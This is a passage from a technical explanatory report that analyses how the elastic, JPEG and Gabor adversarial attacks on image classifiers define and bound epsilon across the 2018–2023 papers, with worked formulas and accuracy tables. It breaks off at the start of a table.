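Smoothing also limits the difference between neighbouring displacements to about 0.27 times ε. Along a row, the reading positions stay in their original order as long as the displacement falls by less than one pixel from each pixel to the next. Smoothing guarantees this when ε is below about 3.8, so the attack can then only stretch and squeeze the row's contents. At ε = 16, the displacement can fall by as much as 4.3 pixels between neighbours. Where it falls that fast, the attack reads part of the row backwards,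 and the new picture contains a mirrored and squeezed copy of that part. Where it rises that fast, the attack skips several pixels at a time, and some of the picture disappears. The ImageNet-100 settings of 0.25, 0.5 and 2 are below the threshold, 4 is just above it, and 8 and 16 are well above it. Raising ε from 2 to 16 therefore permits new kinds of damage as well as larger shifts.

The published formula doesn't specify how to handle the borders. At the edge of the picture, the smoothing kernel extends past the last entry of W, and a displaced position can fall outside the picture. If the code fills the missing entries of W with zeros, a uniform field of 16 produces a displacement of only about 9 pixels at the middle of an edge.

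### How the 2018 attack limits distortion

Xiao and colleagues set no upper limit on displacement. Their attack looks for the displacement field f that minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{adv}(x,f)+\tau\,\mathcal{L}_{flow}(f)$$

The first term is the lead that the strongest other class has over the target class in the network's raw scores. It stays at zero once the target class has won. The second term adds up the differences between the displacements of neighbouring pixels:

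$$\mathcal{L}_{flow}(f)=\sum_{p}\sum_{q\in\mathcal{N}(p)}\sqrt{(\Delta u_p-\Delta u_q)^2+(\Delta v_p-\Delta v_q)^2}$$

Here Δu and Δv are the two components of a pixel's displacement, and q runs over the neighbours of pixel p. The weight τ, which is 0.05 in all the paper's experiments, determines how heavily an uneven field is penalised relative to a failed attack. Once the attack has fooled the network, only the second term is left to reduce, so the search tends towards the smoothest deformation that still works.

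This penalty depends on how differently neighbouring pixels move, not on how far they move. Shifting the whole picture by 16 pixels adds nothing to the penalty, whereas the same shift requires ε = 16 in the later attack by Kang and colleagues. If each pixel has four neighbours, moving one pixel by one position while its neighbours stay in place adds 0.4 to the objective. Xiao's attacker may do this whenever the gain in the first term exceeds 0.4. Kang's attacker can't, because even at ε = 16 a lone entry moves its pixel by only 0.28 positions.

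The unpenalised whole-picture shift seems to matter little in practice. *Pareto Adversarial Robustness* (2021) reports that the 2018 attack tends to rearrange pixels within particular regions, whatever the value of τ. A likely reason is that the gradient comes from only four neighbouring pixels, so a search that starts from an undistorted picture finds small local gains long before a large common shift.

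Without a limit on deformation, the attack nearly always succeeds. Xiao and colleagues report success rates between 99.95% and 100% against three networks trained on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, and rates of 99.56% and 98.84% against two networks trained on the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10. These rates don't measure how much deformation a network can withstand, because the attack deforms each image as much as it needs to. As visual evidence that it doesn't need much, they show examples in which the digits bend smoothly, and they argue that people barely notice because handwriting varies in the same way.

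Later researchers had trouble measuring the attack's strength. *Generalizing Universal Adversarial Attacks Beyond Additive Perturbations* (2020), which uses the same penalty, notes that the balancing weight may differ between datasets, which leaves the size of the distortion unclear. *Pareto Adversarial Robustness* replaces the penalty with a bound on the displacements. Without smoothing, a bound on each displacement would let one pixel move alone as far as the whole picture could move together. The construction with W and V limits the displacements and enforces smoothness, and it gives the attack a fixed perturbation set at each ε. Evaluators can then run it at several strengths and plot accuracy against ε, which the 2018 attack doesn't allow.

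### Training against displaced pixels

Learning to resist elastic attacks might not help against other attacks, because displacement changes pixel values so differently. Kang and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks against elastic attacks of various strengths and tested them against all five of their attack types. Training at ε = 4 or more generally raised accuracy against elastic attacks of that strength, but lowered it against every other type. Accuracy fell at all the tested strengths of the other attacks, so the drop can't be due to which ε values they picked.

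Resistance to changes in pixel values doesn't carry over well to warping either. In the middle version of *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues test a network trained against L2 attacks at ε = 9,600. It appears to resist the elastic attack when the attack's ε is small, but its accuracy collapses when that ε is large. Testing only small displacements would have suggested that L2 training protects against warping.

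The 2019 version describes training a network against both attacks at once. Each step generated two attacked images, one from an L-infinity attack at ε = 8 and one from an elastic attack at ε = 4, and the network trained on the one with the higher loss. It reached about 90% accuracy against both attacks on the training images. On new images, one run kept 74% against elastic and 35% against L-infinity, while a second run that differed only in its random seed kept 44% against elastic and 47% against L-infinity. A network trained against only the elastic attack kept 76% against it, and one trained against only the L-infinity attack kept 74%. At these strengths, the jointly trained network mostly learned to handle the attacked training images. Joint training went better at smaller values of ε, so the result doesn't show that the two kinds of resistance are incompatible.

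### The same epsilon on a smaller picture

Because ε is measured in pixels, the same ε is a larger relative displacement on a smaller image. On an image 224 pixels wide, the top setting of 16 is about 7% of the width. On CIFAR-10 images, which are 32 pixels wide, the top setting of 8 is 25% of the width, a relative displacement 3.5 times as large.

The README's scores for networks trained against the elastic attack provide a rough check on which of the two matters more. The table pairs settings that allow similar displacements relative to image width.

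| CIFAR-10 ε | Share of width | Accuracy | ImageNet-100 ε | Share of width | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.8% | 81.3% | 2 | 0.9% | 78.1% |
| 0.5 | 1.6% | 72.1% | 4 | 1.8% | 75.6% |
| 1 | 3.1% | 58.2% | 8 | 3.6% | 57.0% |
| 2 | 6.3% | 45.4% | 16 | 7.1% | 22.5% |
| 8 | 25% | 27.8% | none | | |

The first three pairs agree to within four points. Scores at equal ε are much further apart. With ε = 2, for example, accuracy is 45.4% on CIFAR-10 and 78.1% on ImageNet-100. Share of width is therefore a better guide than ε, at least for moderate displacements. It is still a rough guide, because the networks differ and a random guess is right 10% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 1% of the time on ImageNet-100.

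No ImageNet-100 setting corresponds to the last row, which would require an ε of 56. A user of the released code, cassidylaidlaw, opened an issue titled "Elastic attack bounds on CIFAR-10 seem to be too large", and also proposed fixes to the Gabor and JPEG attacks. Ecosyste.ms' *ddkang/advex-uar issues and pull requests* shows the issue as open, and the README still gives 8 as the top value. That value does seem large, since a displacement of 8 pixels can move an object by a quarter of the width of a CIFAR-10 picture, and the next value down in the list is 2.

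Smoothing makes the CIFAR-10 values harder to interpret. The middle version describes the kernel as 25 by 25 with a standard deviation of about 3 "for a 224×224 image", which may mean that smaller images get a smaller kernel. If the standard deviation stays at 3 pixels, a single raw entry at ε = 8 moves its pixel by 0.14 pixels. If it shrinks in proportion to the image, to about 0.43 pixels, the same entry moves its pixel by 6.2 pixels. The maximum displacement is 8 pixels in both cases, but with the smaller kernel the attacker could move pixels almost individually and break the image into fragments.

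Kang and colleagues thought that both the elastic and the JPEG attack needed full-size images. Small images are a problem for the elastic attack because an object's distinguishing parts may be only two or three pixels wide in a 32-pixel image, and a displacement large enough to matter can push one part on top of another.

### The 2023 version and its L2 bound

Kaufmann and colleagues keep the Flow formula and still smooth the displacement field with a Gaussian kernel, but they replace the L-infinity bound with an L2 bound. The low, medium and high settings are 0.1, 0.25 and 0.5 for both ImageNet and CIFAR-10. They don't state the unit for these settings or the size of the kernel.

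The most literal reading is that δ is the raw field W in pixels and ε bounds the L2 norm of all 100,352 numbers together, but this is probably wrong because it would make the attack almost harmless. With the 2019 kernel, no displacement along an axis could exceed 0.094 times ε, or about 0.02 pixels at the medium setting. Even on a picture full of black and white edges, the total change in pixel values would have an L2 norm of at most about 156, or 0.6 on the 0 to 1 scale. The L2-trained ResNet-50 mentioned earlier was trained against changes of up to 5 on that scale, about eight times as large. Such small changes could hardly explain why its accuracy falls from 56.1% on unaltered images to 11.9% under the medium elastic attack.

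Two details could make the displacements larger. Functions that warp images often number positions from −1 at one edge of the picture to 1 at the other, so one unit is half the width, or 112 pixels here. The L2 norm could also apply to each pixel's displacement separately rather than to the whole field. Together, these possibilities give four readings of ε = 0.25, again with the 2019 kernel. The last column assumes that the random starting values are spread evenly over the permitted range.

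| What the L2 norm measures | Largest displacement along one axis | Typical displacement at a random start |
|---|---|---|
| Whole field, in pixels | 0.02 pixels | under 0.0001 pixels |
| Whole field, in half-widths | 2.6 pixels | 0.008 pixels |
| Each displacement, in pixels | 0.25 pixels | 0.01 pixels |
| Each displacement, in half-widths | 28 pixels | 1.3 pixels |

In the test without optimisation described earlier, random elastic displacements lowered an ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy by about 12 points. This is evidence against the first three rows, because moving pixels by a hundredth of their width or less should have almost no effect. The fourth row could explain the drop, but it allows displacements well beyond the strongest 2019 setting, under which the best network trained against the attack scored 22.5%. ConvNeXt-V2-large, a large network with no adversarial training, scored 39.1%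 under the medium attack of 2023. The two tests used different networks and classes, but a score that high is unlikely if the attack could move pixels by 28 positions.

No row fits all of these results well. The 2023 kernel may be narrower than the 2019 one, or the starting values may follow another rule. Kaufmann and colleagues use the same three settings for both datasets, which would be natural if ε were a share of the image's width, but this is weak evidence because they also use the same JPEG settings for both. The published description therefore doesn't establish the unit, and converting 0.25 into pixels requires the source file that turns δ into displacements. The 2019 list for ImageNet-100 also includes an elastic ε of 0.25, its weakest setting, where it limits each raw displacement to a quarter of a pixel along each axis.

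## The Gabor attack: adding rendered noise

The Gabor attack adds a separate texture of stripes to the image, whereas the JPEG and elastic attacks change what is already there. In the first two versions of *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, ε is most likely a factor that multiplies the finished texture, with listed values from 6.25 to 1,600. In the 2023 version, ε limits the numbers that generate the texture and lies between 0.02 and 0.06.

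### The kernel

The texture consists of many copies of a small striped patch, the Gabor kernel. In *Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks to Gabor Noise*, Co, Muñoz-González and Lupu give its value at a point x pixels across and y pixels down from its centre:

$$g(x,y)=\kappa\, e^{-\pi\sigma^2(x^2+y^2)}\cos\bigl[2\pi\lambda(x\cos\omega+y\sin\omega)\bigr]$$

The exponential is a Gaussian envelope, highest at the centre. Multiplying it by the cosine wave gives a patch of stripes that fade towards the edge. The patch's peak value is κ. The frequency λ is the number of waves per pixel, so stripes with λ = 1/16 repeat every 16 pixels. The angle ω sets the orientation of the stripes, which are vertical at ω = 0 and horizontal at ω = π/2. Adding π to ω gives the same kernel.

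The remaining parameter, σ, controls the bandwidth. A larger σ makes the envelope narrower: it falls to half its height 0.47/σ pixels from the centre. A narrow envelope only has room for a stripe or two, so the patch mixes a wide range of frequencies. With σ = 0.05 and λ = 1/16, the envelope falls to half its height at 9.4 pixels, and the patch mostly contains waves that repeat every 12 to 24 pixels. The table gives this kernel's values to the right of its centre, with κ = 1 and ω = 0.

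| Distance in pixels | Envelope | Cosine | Kernel value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0 | 0.00 |
| 8 | 0.60 | −1 | −0.60 |
| 16 | 0.13 | 1 | 0.13 |
| 24 | 0.01 | −1 | −0.01 |

### From one kernel to a texture

Lagae and co-authors introduced Gabor noise in 2009 as a way for computer graphics programs to generate textures. The program starts from a map S of the same size as the picture. The map is zero at nearly every pixel and holds a random weight wᵢ at each of a few scattered points pᵢ. The program places a kernel at every point, multiplies it by the weight there, and adds up the results:

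$$G(p)=\sum_i w_i\, g(p-p_i)$$

This operation is the convolution of S with g. Suppose one point at (100, 100) has weight 1 and another at (108, 100) has weight −0.5. At (100, 100), the first kernel contributes 1 and the second contributes −0.5 × −0.60, or 0.30, for a total of 1.30. If the second weight were +0.5, the total would be 0.70. The weights therefore determine where neighbouring patches reinforce or cancel each other.

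Because the points and weights are random, some regions of the texture have strong stripes and others have hardly any. Variance normalisation evens this out. Co and colleagues use an algorithm by Neyret and Heitz so that the stripes swing between the same lowest and highest values across the whole pattern. In simplified form, the algorithm estimates the strength s(p) of the noise around each pixel and divides by it:

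$$N(p)=\frac{G(p)}{s(p)}$$

If all the weights double, G and s double too, and N stays the same. Normalisation thus cancels any uniform scaling of the weights, which affects what ε means.

### The attack step by step

For the versions before 2023, the most likely form of the attack is

$$x'=\mathrm{clip}\bigl(x+\varepsilon\,N\bigr)$$

where clip returns every value to the range 0 to 255. PGD then runs as follows:

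1. Choose the kernels and scatter random weights over an otherwise empty map.
2. Render the noise from the kernels and the map, and normalise it.
3. Multiply the noise by ε, add it to the picture, and clip the result.
4. Run the classifier and compute how the loss responds to each pixel.
5. Work out from this how the loss responds to each latent variable, take a small step, and return the variables to their allowed range.
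6. Render the noise again and repeat.

The fifth step is simple if the latent variables are the weights. Leaving out normalisation, the gradient for one weight is

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{loss}}{\partial w_i}=\varepsilon\sum_{p}g(p-p_i)\,\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{loss}}{\partial x'(p)}$$

where the sum runs over the pixels that clipping leaves alone. Suppose the pixel gradient is +2 at the centre of a kernel, −1 eight pixels to the right and +1 sixteen pixels to the right, and zero elsewhere. With the kernel values from the table, the sum is 2 + 0.60 + 0.13 = 2.73, so an attacker who wants a higher loss raises this weight. One weight moves hundreds of pixels together, in fixed proportions. The attacker therefore has far less freedom than in an L-infinity attack, where every pixel value has its own variable.

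Rendering the noise doesn't involve the image, so the same latent variables produce the same stripes on a plain blue sky as on a crowded street. An elastic attack, by contrast, can't change the plain sky.

If the points stay where the first step put them, the perturbation set is partly random. Two runs on the same picture at the same ε then search different sets of altered images, and one set may contain an adversarial example while the other does not. In the elastic attack, the set depends only on the picture and ε.

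### Weights or kernel settings

The three versions differ on which numbers PGD adjusts. According to the 2019 version, it adjusts the sparse noise, meaning the map of weights. Kaufmann and colleagues likewise write in 2023 that the attack optimises the sparse tensor to which it applies the kernels. But in the middle version, Kang, Sun and colleagues write that the attack optimises the kernels' parameters, such as orientation and bandwidth.

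An attacker who can adjust only the weights can strengthen, weaken or invert the stripes in each place, but can't rotate them or change their spacing. If the kernel parameters are also free, the attacker can rotate the stripes to match the direction the classifier is most sensitive to.

The middle version also says that the optimisation parameters start from a sparse random matrix, which is evidence against its own description. Such a start makes sense for weights, most of which are zero, but not for orientations and bandwidths, because a kernel with a bandwidth of zero would have an envelope that never fades. The attack therefore more likely optimises the weights in all three versions, although an attack could adjust the orientations and bandwidths too.

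The README of the released code lists Gabor among the attacks but doesn't name its latent variables, so they have to be identified from the attack's source file. According to Ecosyste.ms, the Gabor attack broke in PyTorch 1.8. A repaired copy may differ from the one that produced the published scores, so anyone running the file should check which copy they have.

It is also unclear whether PGD can change the entries of the map that start at zero. In the 2023 description of the snow attack, PGD changes only the non-zero entries of a similar tensor, but the description of Gabor doesn't include this restriction. If PGD could change every entry, a 224 by 224 pixel image would have 50,176 weights, and the map would soon stop being sparse.

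### Epsilon as a multiplier

As mentioned earlier, the latent space in the middle version doesn't depend on ε, which suggests a multiplier. Two further details support this reading.

The step size is the first reason to doubt that ε bounds the latent variables. In training, PGD takes ten steps of 0.01 for the Gabor attack at every ε, so it can move a latent variable by a total of about 0.1. If ε were a bound on these variables, a setting of 1,600 would allow a range far larger than PGD could cover.

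The other detail is variance normalisation, which the middle version also uses. If ε limited the weights before normalisation, the division would cancel it, and limits of 6.25 and 1,600 would permit the same patterns. But networks trained against the attack keep 84.0% accuracy at 6.25 and 14.6% at 1,600, according to the README by Kang, Sun and colleagues. Epsilon must therefore act after normalisation, or somewhere else that the division can't remove it.

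Neither detail is as good evidence as the line of code that adds the noise to the image, and the README gives no formula or unit. The best reading of the 2019 and middle versions is that epsilon is a multiplier, but the published descriptions don't confirm it.

As a multiplier, ε equals the largest pixel change only if the pattern's maximum absolute value is 1 and clipping removes nothing. If that maximum were 0.1, ε = 25 would change pixels by at most 2.5. The published texts don't give the maximum, so they don't show how to convert ε into grey levels.

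### Settings above 255

Three of the six Gabor settings for ImageNet-100 are 400, 800 and 1,600. None of these can be the largest change to a pixel, because pixel values range from 0 to 255 and so can't change by more than 255.

An L-infinity attack with ε = 255 has no constraint. The attacker could replace the picture with a photograph of something else, and no classifier could be expected to give the original label. Under the Gabor attack at ε = 400, networks trained against it still classify 66.2% of images correctly, so the limit on the attacker must come from the shape of the pattern rather than from ε.

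Clipping brings the oversized values back into the valid pixel range. If the pattern equals 0.2 at some pixel and ε is 1,600, the attack adds 320. A pixel of 120 becomes 440, which clipping reduces to 255, so the real change is 135. At ε = 800 the sum is 280, which is also clipped to 255, so doubling ε has no effect at that pixel. It only matters at pixels where the pattern is close to zero.

The table shows how this slows the growth in damage for mid-grey pixels of 127.5. The middle column is for cosine stripes of height 1 across the whole picture. The last column is for a single unnormalised kernel like the one above, measured along its central stripe.

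| ε | Pixels that end up black or white | Distance at which one kernel still turns a pixel white |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0% | none |
| 400 | 79% | 12.1 pixels |
| 800 | 90% | 15.3 pixels |
| 1,600 | 95% | 17.9 pixels |

Raising ε from 400 to 1,600 quadruples the unclipped noise but widens the white part of the stripe by only about half. With full stripes, most of the picture is already gone at 400, and the rest is visible only in thin bands between the black and white areas.

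Clipping also affects the search. Once a pixel has reached 0 or 255, a slightly stronger pattern doesn't change it, so its gradient is zero and it contributes nothing to the sum for the weights. At high ε, PGD can use only the pixels that still show some of the original picture.

The scores give a rough idea of the pattern's height. In the middle version, an ordinary ResNet-50 has a UAR of 4.9% against Gabor. UAR is the sum of the model's accuracies at the six settings, divided by the same sum for models trained against the attack, which is 369.1 in the README's list. The ResNet-50's accuracies therefore add up to about 18 percentage points, so its accuracy at ε = 6.25 is at most about 18%, compared with 94.2% on unaltered images. If the pattern's height were 0.01, that setting would change no pixel by more than 0.06 grey levels, which could hardly cause such a drop.

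A height near 1 is easier to believe at the weak end of the range. At the strong end, it would leave most pixels black or white, yet trained networks could still recognise two thirds of the images at ε = 400. Gaps in the noise would help to explain this. Kang, Sun and colleagues describe the attack as occluding the image spatially, and if the kernels are far enough apart, parts of the image between them stay clear.

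### The 2023 bound

Kaufmann and colleagues set ε to 0.02, 0.04 and 0.06 for low, medium and high distortion on ImageNet, and to 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04 on CIFAR-10. In their general formula, ε bounds the L-infinity norm of the latent variables δ.

If δ is the whole sparse tensor, no weight can exceed ε in absolute value. The change at a pixel p then obeys

$$|x'(p)-x(p)|\le\varepsilon\sum_i|g(p-p_i)|$$

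so it depends on how many kernels overlap there. With the example kernel and one point for every hundred pixels, the sum is about 2.5. At ε = 0.04 the noise could change a pixel by up to 0.10 on the 0 to 1 scale, or about 26 grey levels. A single isolated kernel could change it by 10. The notation resembles that of a pixel bound, but the same ε allows a larger change if the points are denser or the kernels wider.

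This calculation also makes it unlikely that PGD can freely change every entry of the tensor. If a kernel were centred on each pixel, the sum would be about 255, so ε = 0.04 would allow a change of ten times a pixel's full range. A much smaller or lower kernel would avoid this, but the 2023 text doesn't give the kernel's size.

Whether a pattern remains at ε = 0 depends on what δ stands for. If δ is the tensor itself, a zero bound makes every weight zero, so the convolution gives zero and the picture is unchanged. If δ is a change to a tensor that already holds random weights, the random pattern stays on the picture even at ε = 0, and the bound limits only how far the attacker can improve it. The 2023 description fits the first case more literally, since the tensor is what the attack optimises there, but it doesn't cover what happens at zero.

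The ordinary ResNet-50's drop in accuracy under unoptimised noise, described earlier, doesn't show which of the two cases holds. A fixed random pattern would easily explain the drop, and so would random weights within the bound, because noise of a few grey levels is enough to disturb such a network.

A third possibility is that the 2023 code still multiplies a finished pattern by ε but works with pixels between 0 and 1. The table compares the three possibilities at the medium setting. The first two rows use the example kernel and point density, and the last uses a pattern of height 1.

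| Role of ε in 2023 | Picture at ε = 0 | Largest pixel change at ε = 0.04, in grey levels |
|---|---|---|
| Bound on all the weights | The original | 26 |
| Bound on changes to fixed random weights | The original plus a random pattern | 26 beyond the random pattern |
| Multiplier | The original | 10 |

The third row contradicts the paper's formula but has some numerical support: dividing the two weakest settings of the 2019 code, 6.25 and 12.5, by 255 gives 0.025 and 0.049, which both fall within the new range. Variance normalisation is another reason to favour the third row. If the 2023 attack still normalises the noise after applying the weights, a bound on the weights would have no effect, and low, medium and high distortion would be equally strong. If it has dropped normalisation, the bound works as defined in the formula. Settling this requires checking the source file.

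### One pattern for many images

Co and colleagues render a Gabor noise pattern from random settings and add the same pattern to thousands of images, without optimising it for any one of them. A pattern that changes a classifier's prediction on a large share of images is called a universal adversarial perturbation. The attacker needs no gradients and no access to the classifier's internals.

They expected Gabor noise to excite the filters it resembles. Earlier universal perturbations, which other researchers had computed from a network's parameters, contain similar stripes.

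For each experiment, 1,000 patterns were rendered, and each was added to 5,000 images from ImageNet's validation set. All the kernels in a pattern had the same settings and weight, so its stripes had the same direction and thickness. The pattern was normalised, and the noise was limited to an L-infinity norm of 12.

This ε bounds how much any pixel can change. The noise is added directly to the image, and its largest entry is 12. The paper converts this to 12/256, which implies the usual 0–255 pixel scale. Clipping could only make the change smaller. The multiplier equals the pixel bound because Co and colleagues fix the height of the pattern. In the later Gabor attack, the multiplier would give a known pixel bound only if the pattern's height were also known.

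Their main measure, the universal evasion rate, is the share of images whose predicted class changes when the noise is added. It ignores the true labels, so it is not an error rate. An image that the network already mislabelled counts if the noise changes its label, even to the right one. Their baseline was noise in which every value is randomly +12 or −12.

| Network | Median Gabor pattern | Middle half of the Gabor patterns | Median random noise |
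|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 34.9% | 32.8% to 36.9% | 13.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 46.8% | 44.3% to 50.1% | 25.8% |
| VGG-19 | 55.5% | 49.3% to 61.5% | 21.0% |

If anything, the comparison favors the random noise. It changes every value by the full 12, which gives an L2 length of about 4,660 on a picture of 224 by 224 pixels. Stripes with a height of 12 change many values by less than that, and a plain cosine would have a length of about 3,290. The Gabor patterns changed more predictions with a smaller L2 length, so the arrangement of the noise matters as well as its size.

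ResNet-50 was more sensitive than VGG-19 to random noise but less sensitive to Gabor noise.

Patterns that were strong against one network also worked on others. The ten patterns to which VGG-19 was most sensitive changed 69.7% to 71.4% of its predictions, 50.7% to 53.4% of ResNet-50's and 37.9% to 39.4% of Inception v3's. Results varied much more from image to image than from pattern to pattern, so an average over images hides large differences. On ResNet-50, a quarter of the images changed class under 7.0% of the patterns or fewer, while another quarter changed under 84.6% or more.

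The width of the envelope and the direction of the stripes made little difference to the evasion rate. The results for stripe thickness are harder to interpret because the published formula and settings don't match. Co and colleagues draw σ and λ from 1.5 to 9. With σ = 1.5 in the formula, the envelope would fall below a thousandth of its height one pixel from the centre, and the kernel would be a dot. The ranges make more sense if σ is the envelope's width in pixels and λ is the distance between stripes. Co and colleagues do say that λ corresponds to the thickness of the stripes. They also report weaker effects for λ below 0.3, which is outside their stated range, so the threshold is unclear.

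*On Procedural Adversarial Noise Attack And Defense* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2021) extends the approach to Simplex and Worley noise, two other textures from computer graphics. Like Co's method, its attacks need neither gradients nor training data.

The optimised attack keeps some of this universal effect. Kaufmann and colleagues optimised Gabor noise against a ResNet-50, then tested the images on a ViT-small, which has a different design. The ViT-small's accuracy was 60.0% on these images, compared with 78.5% on clean images and 66.1% on images with random, unoptimised noise. The random noise alone would therefore have caused about two thirds of the drop.

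### Which networks resist the stripes

To make networks more robust, Co and colleagues suggest training them on Gabor patterns, which take little compute to generate. The Gabor attack would then no longer test how those networks handle an unfamiliar attack.

Two other kinds of training help somewhat. In the middle version, an ordinary ResNet-50 has a UAR of 4.9% against Gabor. Training on Stylized ImageNet, whose altered textures push a network to rely less on texture, raises this to 8.1%. Training with AugMix, which mixes simple random changes to the training images, gives 11.1%. Both results fit the idea that the stripes exploit a reliance on texture, but most of the weakness remains. Adding Gaussian noise to small patches of the training images has almost no effect, giving a UAR of 5.2%.

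In the 2023 results, network design and pretraining mattered more than L-infinity training. Against Gabor at the medium setting, Swin-base without adversarial training kept 32.0% accuracy, while ViT-base with L-infinity training at 4/255 kept 19.5%. The L-infinity-trained ResNet-50 kept only 1.2%, barely more than the 0.9% of a normally trained ResNet-50. These comparisons use the same attack at the same ε, so they hold whatever the unit of ε is, but they assume that PGD finds harmful patterns equally well on every network. Kaufmann and colleagues ran a stronger attack on DINOv2 under the L-infinity bound, where its accuracy vanished, but they report no such check for Gabor.

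## Why the epsilons cannot be compared with L-infinity epsilon or with each other

In the standard L-infinity attack, ε is the largest permitted change to a pixel value. In the JPEG, elastic and Gabor attacks, ε limits other quantities, and some of those limits changed between versions. Where the published texts are unclear about what ε means, the table gives the most plausible reading.

| Attack and version | What ε sets | Unit | Norm |
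|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, all versions | Change to each pixel value | Grey levels, or a share of the full range in 2023 | L-infinity |
| JPEG, before 2023 | Change to each encoded number | Probably quantisation steps, from an unpublished table | L-infinity, with L2 and L1 variants |
| JPEG, 2023 | Change to each encoded number | Not defined, written in 255ths | L-infinity |
| Elastic, before 2023 | Displacement before smoothing | Pixels | L-infinity |
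| Elastic, 2023 | Displacement variables | Not stated | L2 |
| Gabor, before 2023 | Probably a factor on the finished texture | Grey levels, if the texture has a height of 1 | None |
| Gabor, 2023 | Weights behind the texture, going by the formula | Not stated | L-infinity |

The notation makes it easy to miss these differences. Kaufmann and colleagues list the medium settings of 2023 in a single column, all under the L-infinity norm: 4/255 for the standard attack, 3/255 for JPEG and 0.04 for Gabor. Only the standard attack's value is a limit in grey levels, in this case 4. The JPEG and Gabor values look like limits of 3 and about 10 grey levels but are not.

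### No conversion factor works for every image

Values in different units can be compared if they measure the same thing. One formula converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, for example, because both measure temperature. A formula for ε would have to convert an elastic ε of, say, 1 into an L-infinity ε that permits roughly the same changes in every image.

No formula converts an elastic ε into an L-infinity ε. At ε = 1, the elastic attack changes nothing in a plain sky, but it can change a pixel at a sharp edge by 255. An L-infinity attack with ε below 255 can change every value in the sky but can't make that large a change at the edge. Most photographs contain both flat areas and edges, so each attack can produce images that the other can't.

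Jordan, Manoj and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples*, prove a result of this kind. Suppose a pixel with value x₀₀ reads its new value from a position h pixels along the row and v pixels down the column, both less than 1. If x₁₀ is its neighbour along the row, x₀₁ its neighbour down the column and x₁₁ its diagonal neighbour, bilinear interpolation changes the pixel by

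$$h(1-v)\,(x_{10}-x_{00})+v(1-h)\,(x_{01}-x_{00})+hv\,(x_{11}-x_{00})$$

Every term contains a difference between neighbouring pixels. The three weights add up to less than h + v, so a displacement of at most d along each axis changes the pixel by less than 2d times the largest difference.

Suppose the additive limit is 8 grey levels and the displacement limit is a quarter of a pixel. If a pixel's neighbours are all within 16 grey levels of it, displacement alone can't change it by 8. If a directly adjacent neighbour differs from it by more than 32, displacement can change it by more than 8, which addition can't. An attack that adds 8 grey levels to a pixel of the first kind and uses displacement to change one of the second kind by more than 8 produces an image that neither method can produce alone. Jordan and colleagues note that real images almost always meet the conditions of their theorem.

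The gradient gives another view of the same problem. If ε is small and limits each latent variable δₖ separately, the most that the attack can raise the loss is roughly

$$\varepsilon\sum_k\left|\sum_i\frac{\partial x'_i}{\partial\delta_k}\,\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{loss}}{\partial x'_i}\right|$$

where i runs over the pixel values of the altered image x′. In the standard attack, the first derivative is 1 when i and k refer to the same pixel value and 0 otherwise. In the elastic attack, it is the slope of the image's brightness at the reading position, times a smoothing weight. In the JPEG attack it contains an entry of the quantisation table and a cosine, and in the Gabor attack, if the variables are weights, it is the value of the kernel. It falls to zero wherever clipping holds a pixel at 0 or 255. So ε multiplies a different sum in each attack, and in the elastic attack the sum depends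 heavily on the picture.

The attacks also differ in their number of variables. For a 224 by 224 pixel image, the L-infinity attack has 150,528 variables, the elastic attack has 100,352, and the JPEG attack has 75,264 if it stores colour at half the width and height. A Gabor attack with one adjustable weight per hundred pixels would have about 500.

Dividing by the number of variables wouldn't make the epsilons comparable, because the variables don't all act independently. The elastic attack has 100,352 variables, but its smoothing kernel averages over an effective area of about 113 pixels, so by a rough count they are equivalent to at most about 890 independent variables.

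### The same black-and-white picture under each attack

The example image is a greyscale picture of 64 by 64 pixels, with the left half black (0) and the right half white (255). Each attack runs on it at ε = 1, as defined before 2023.

The L-infinity attack can raise every black pixel to 1 and lower every white pixel to 254. The largest change is 1.

The elastic attack can set every raw displacement to one pixel along the row. If we ignore the borders, smoothing leaves this uniform field unchanged, so the picture moves one column to the left. The 64 black pixels next to the boundary turn white, a change of 255, and the other 4,032 pixels do not change.

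For the JPEG attack, we assume that ε counts quantisation steps at quality 50 and that decoding is linear. The boundary between black and white falls between two columns of 8 by 8 blocks, so each block is entirely black or entirely white. Changing a block's average by one step moves its pixels by only 2 grey levels. But the attacker may change all 64 coefficients by one step and choose the signs so that their effects add up at one pixel. The total is largest at the pixel in the second row and second column of the block, where it is about 445 grey levels. Clipping limits the change to 255, so a black pixel can turn white.

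The Gabor attack changes a pixel by at most 1, if ε multiplies a texture with a height of 1.

The table adds the weakest and strongest settings that the released code lists for ImageNet-100.

| Attack | Largest change at ε = 1 | At the weakest setting | At the strongest setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 1 | 1 (ε = 1) | 32 (ε = 32) |
| Elastic | 255 | 64 (ε = 0.25) | 255 (ε = 16) |
| JPEG, L-infinity form | 255 | 28 (ε = 0.0625) | 255 (ε = 2) |
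| Gabor, height 1 | 1 | 6 (ε = 6.25) | 255 (ε = 1,600) |

Converting every ε into a largest pixel change would not put the attacks on one scale, because the largest pixel change is a poor measure of how much an attack reduces accuracy. At the weakest settings, the largest changes in this picture range from 1 to 64. On real photographs at the same settings, the best networks that Kang, Sun and colleagues trained against each attack reach between 84.0% and 85.9% accuracy. The highest of these scores is against the elastic attack, which has the largest pixel change of the four.

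The conversion would also fail for a different image. In an image that fades evenly from black to white across its 64 columns, neighbouring columns differ by about 4 grey levels, so the elastic attack at ε = 1 changes no pixel by more than about 4, compared with 255 for the previous image. The limits of the other three attacks stay the same, apart from clipping.

### Doubling epsilon

In the L-infinity attack, doubling ε doubles the largest pixel change, except where a value reaches 0 or 255. In the elastic attack on the half-black picture, raising ε from 0.25 to 0.5 doubles the largest change from 64 to about 128. Raising ε from 1 to 2 leaves the largest change at 255 but doubles the number of changed pixels. The JPEG attack can already turn a black pixel white at an ε of about 0.57.

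Accuracy responds even less evenly to changes in ε. The next table gives the smallest and largest loss of accuracy, in percentage points, when ε doubles from one listed setting to the next. It uses the scores from Kang, Sun and colleagues for the best networks trained against each attack on ImageNet-100.

| Attack | Smallest loss | Largest loss |
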